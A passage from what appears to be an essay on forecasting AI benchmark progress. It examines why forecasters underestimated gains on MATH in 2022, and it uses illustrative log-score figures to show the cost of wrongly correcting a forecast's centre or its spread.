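The MATH result is harder to classify. In log odds, the forecasters expected a rise of 0.7 and the actual rise was 2.6, so Todd's point about percentages doesn't explain the miss. Samotsvety's median for 2026 was below what AI achieved in 2022, which suggests the centre of the forecast was too low. But MATH was new, with results from only a few models, so nobody had a reliable trend to base the centre on. One reader of Steinhardt's post suggested, admittedly with hindsight, looking at how scores had risen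 on other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, a language test, the best score had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who used such cases would probably have raised the centre and fattened the upper tail.

The 2022 tournament doesn't settle the matter either. AI did better than the forecasters expected on all four questions, which is what we'd see if their central estimates were too low. But one burst of progress may have raised all four results. In that case they count as little more than one surprise, and a failure to allow for jumps would also explain them.

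The distinction matters because the wrong correction can make forecasts worse. If the real mean is 21, the forecaster's log score averages −4.5. Doubling the spread raises it to −3.3, while moving the centre to 21 raises it to −2.5. But if a single jump of 10 points caused the surprise and the forecaster raises the expected yearly gain from 15 to 25, their average score in the ordinary years that follow falls from −2.5 to −8.1.
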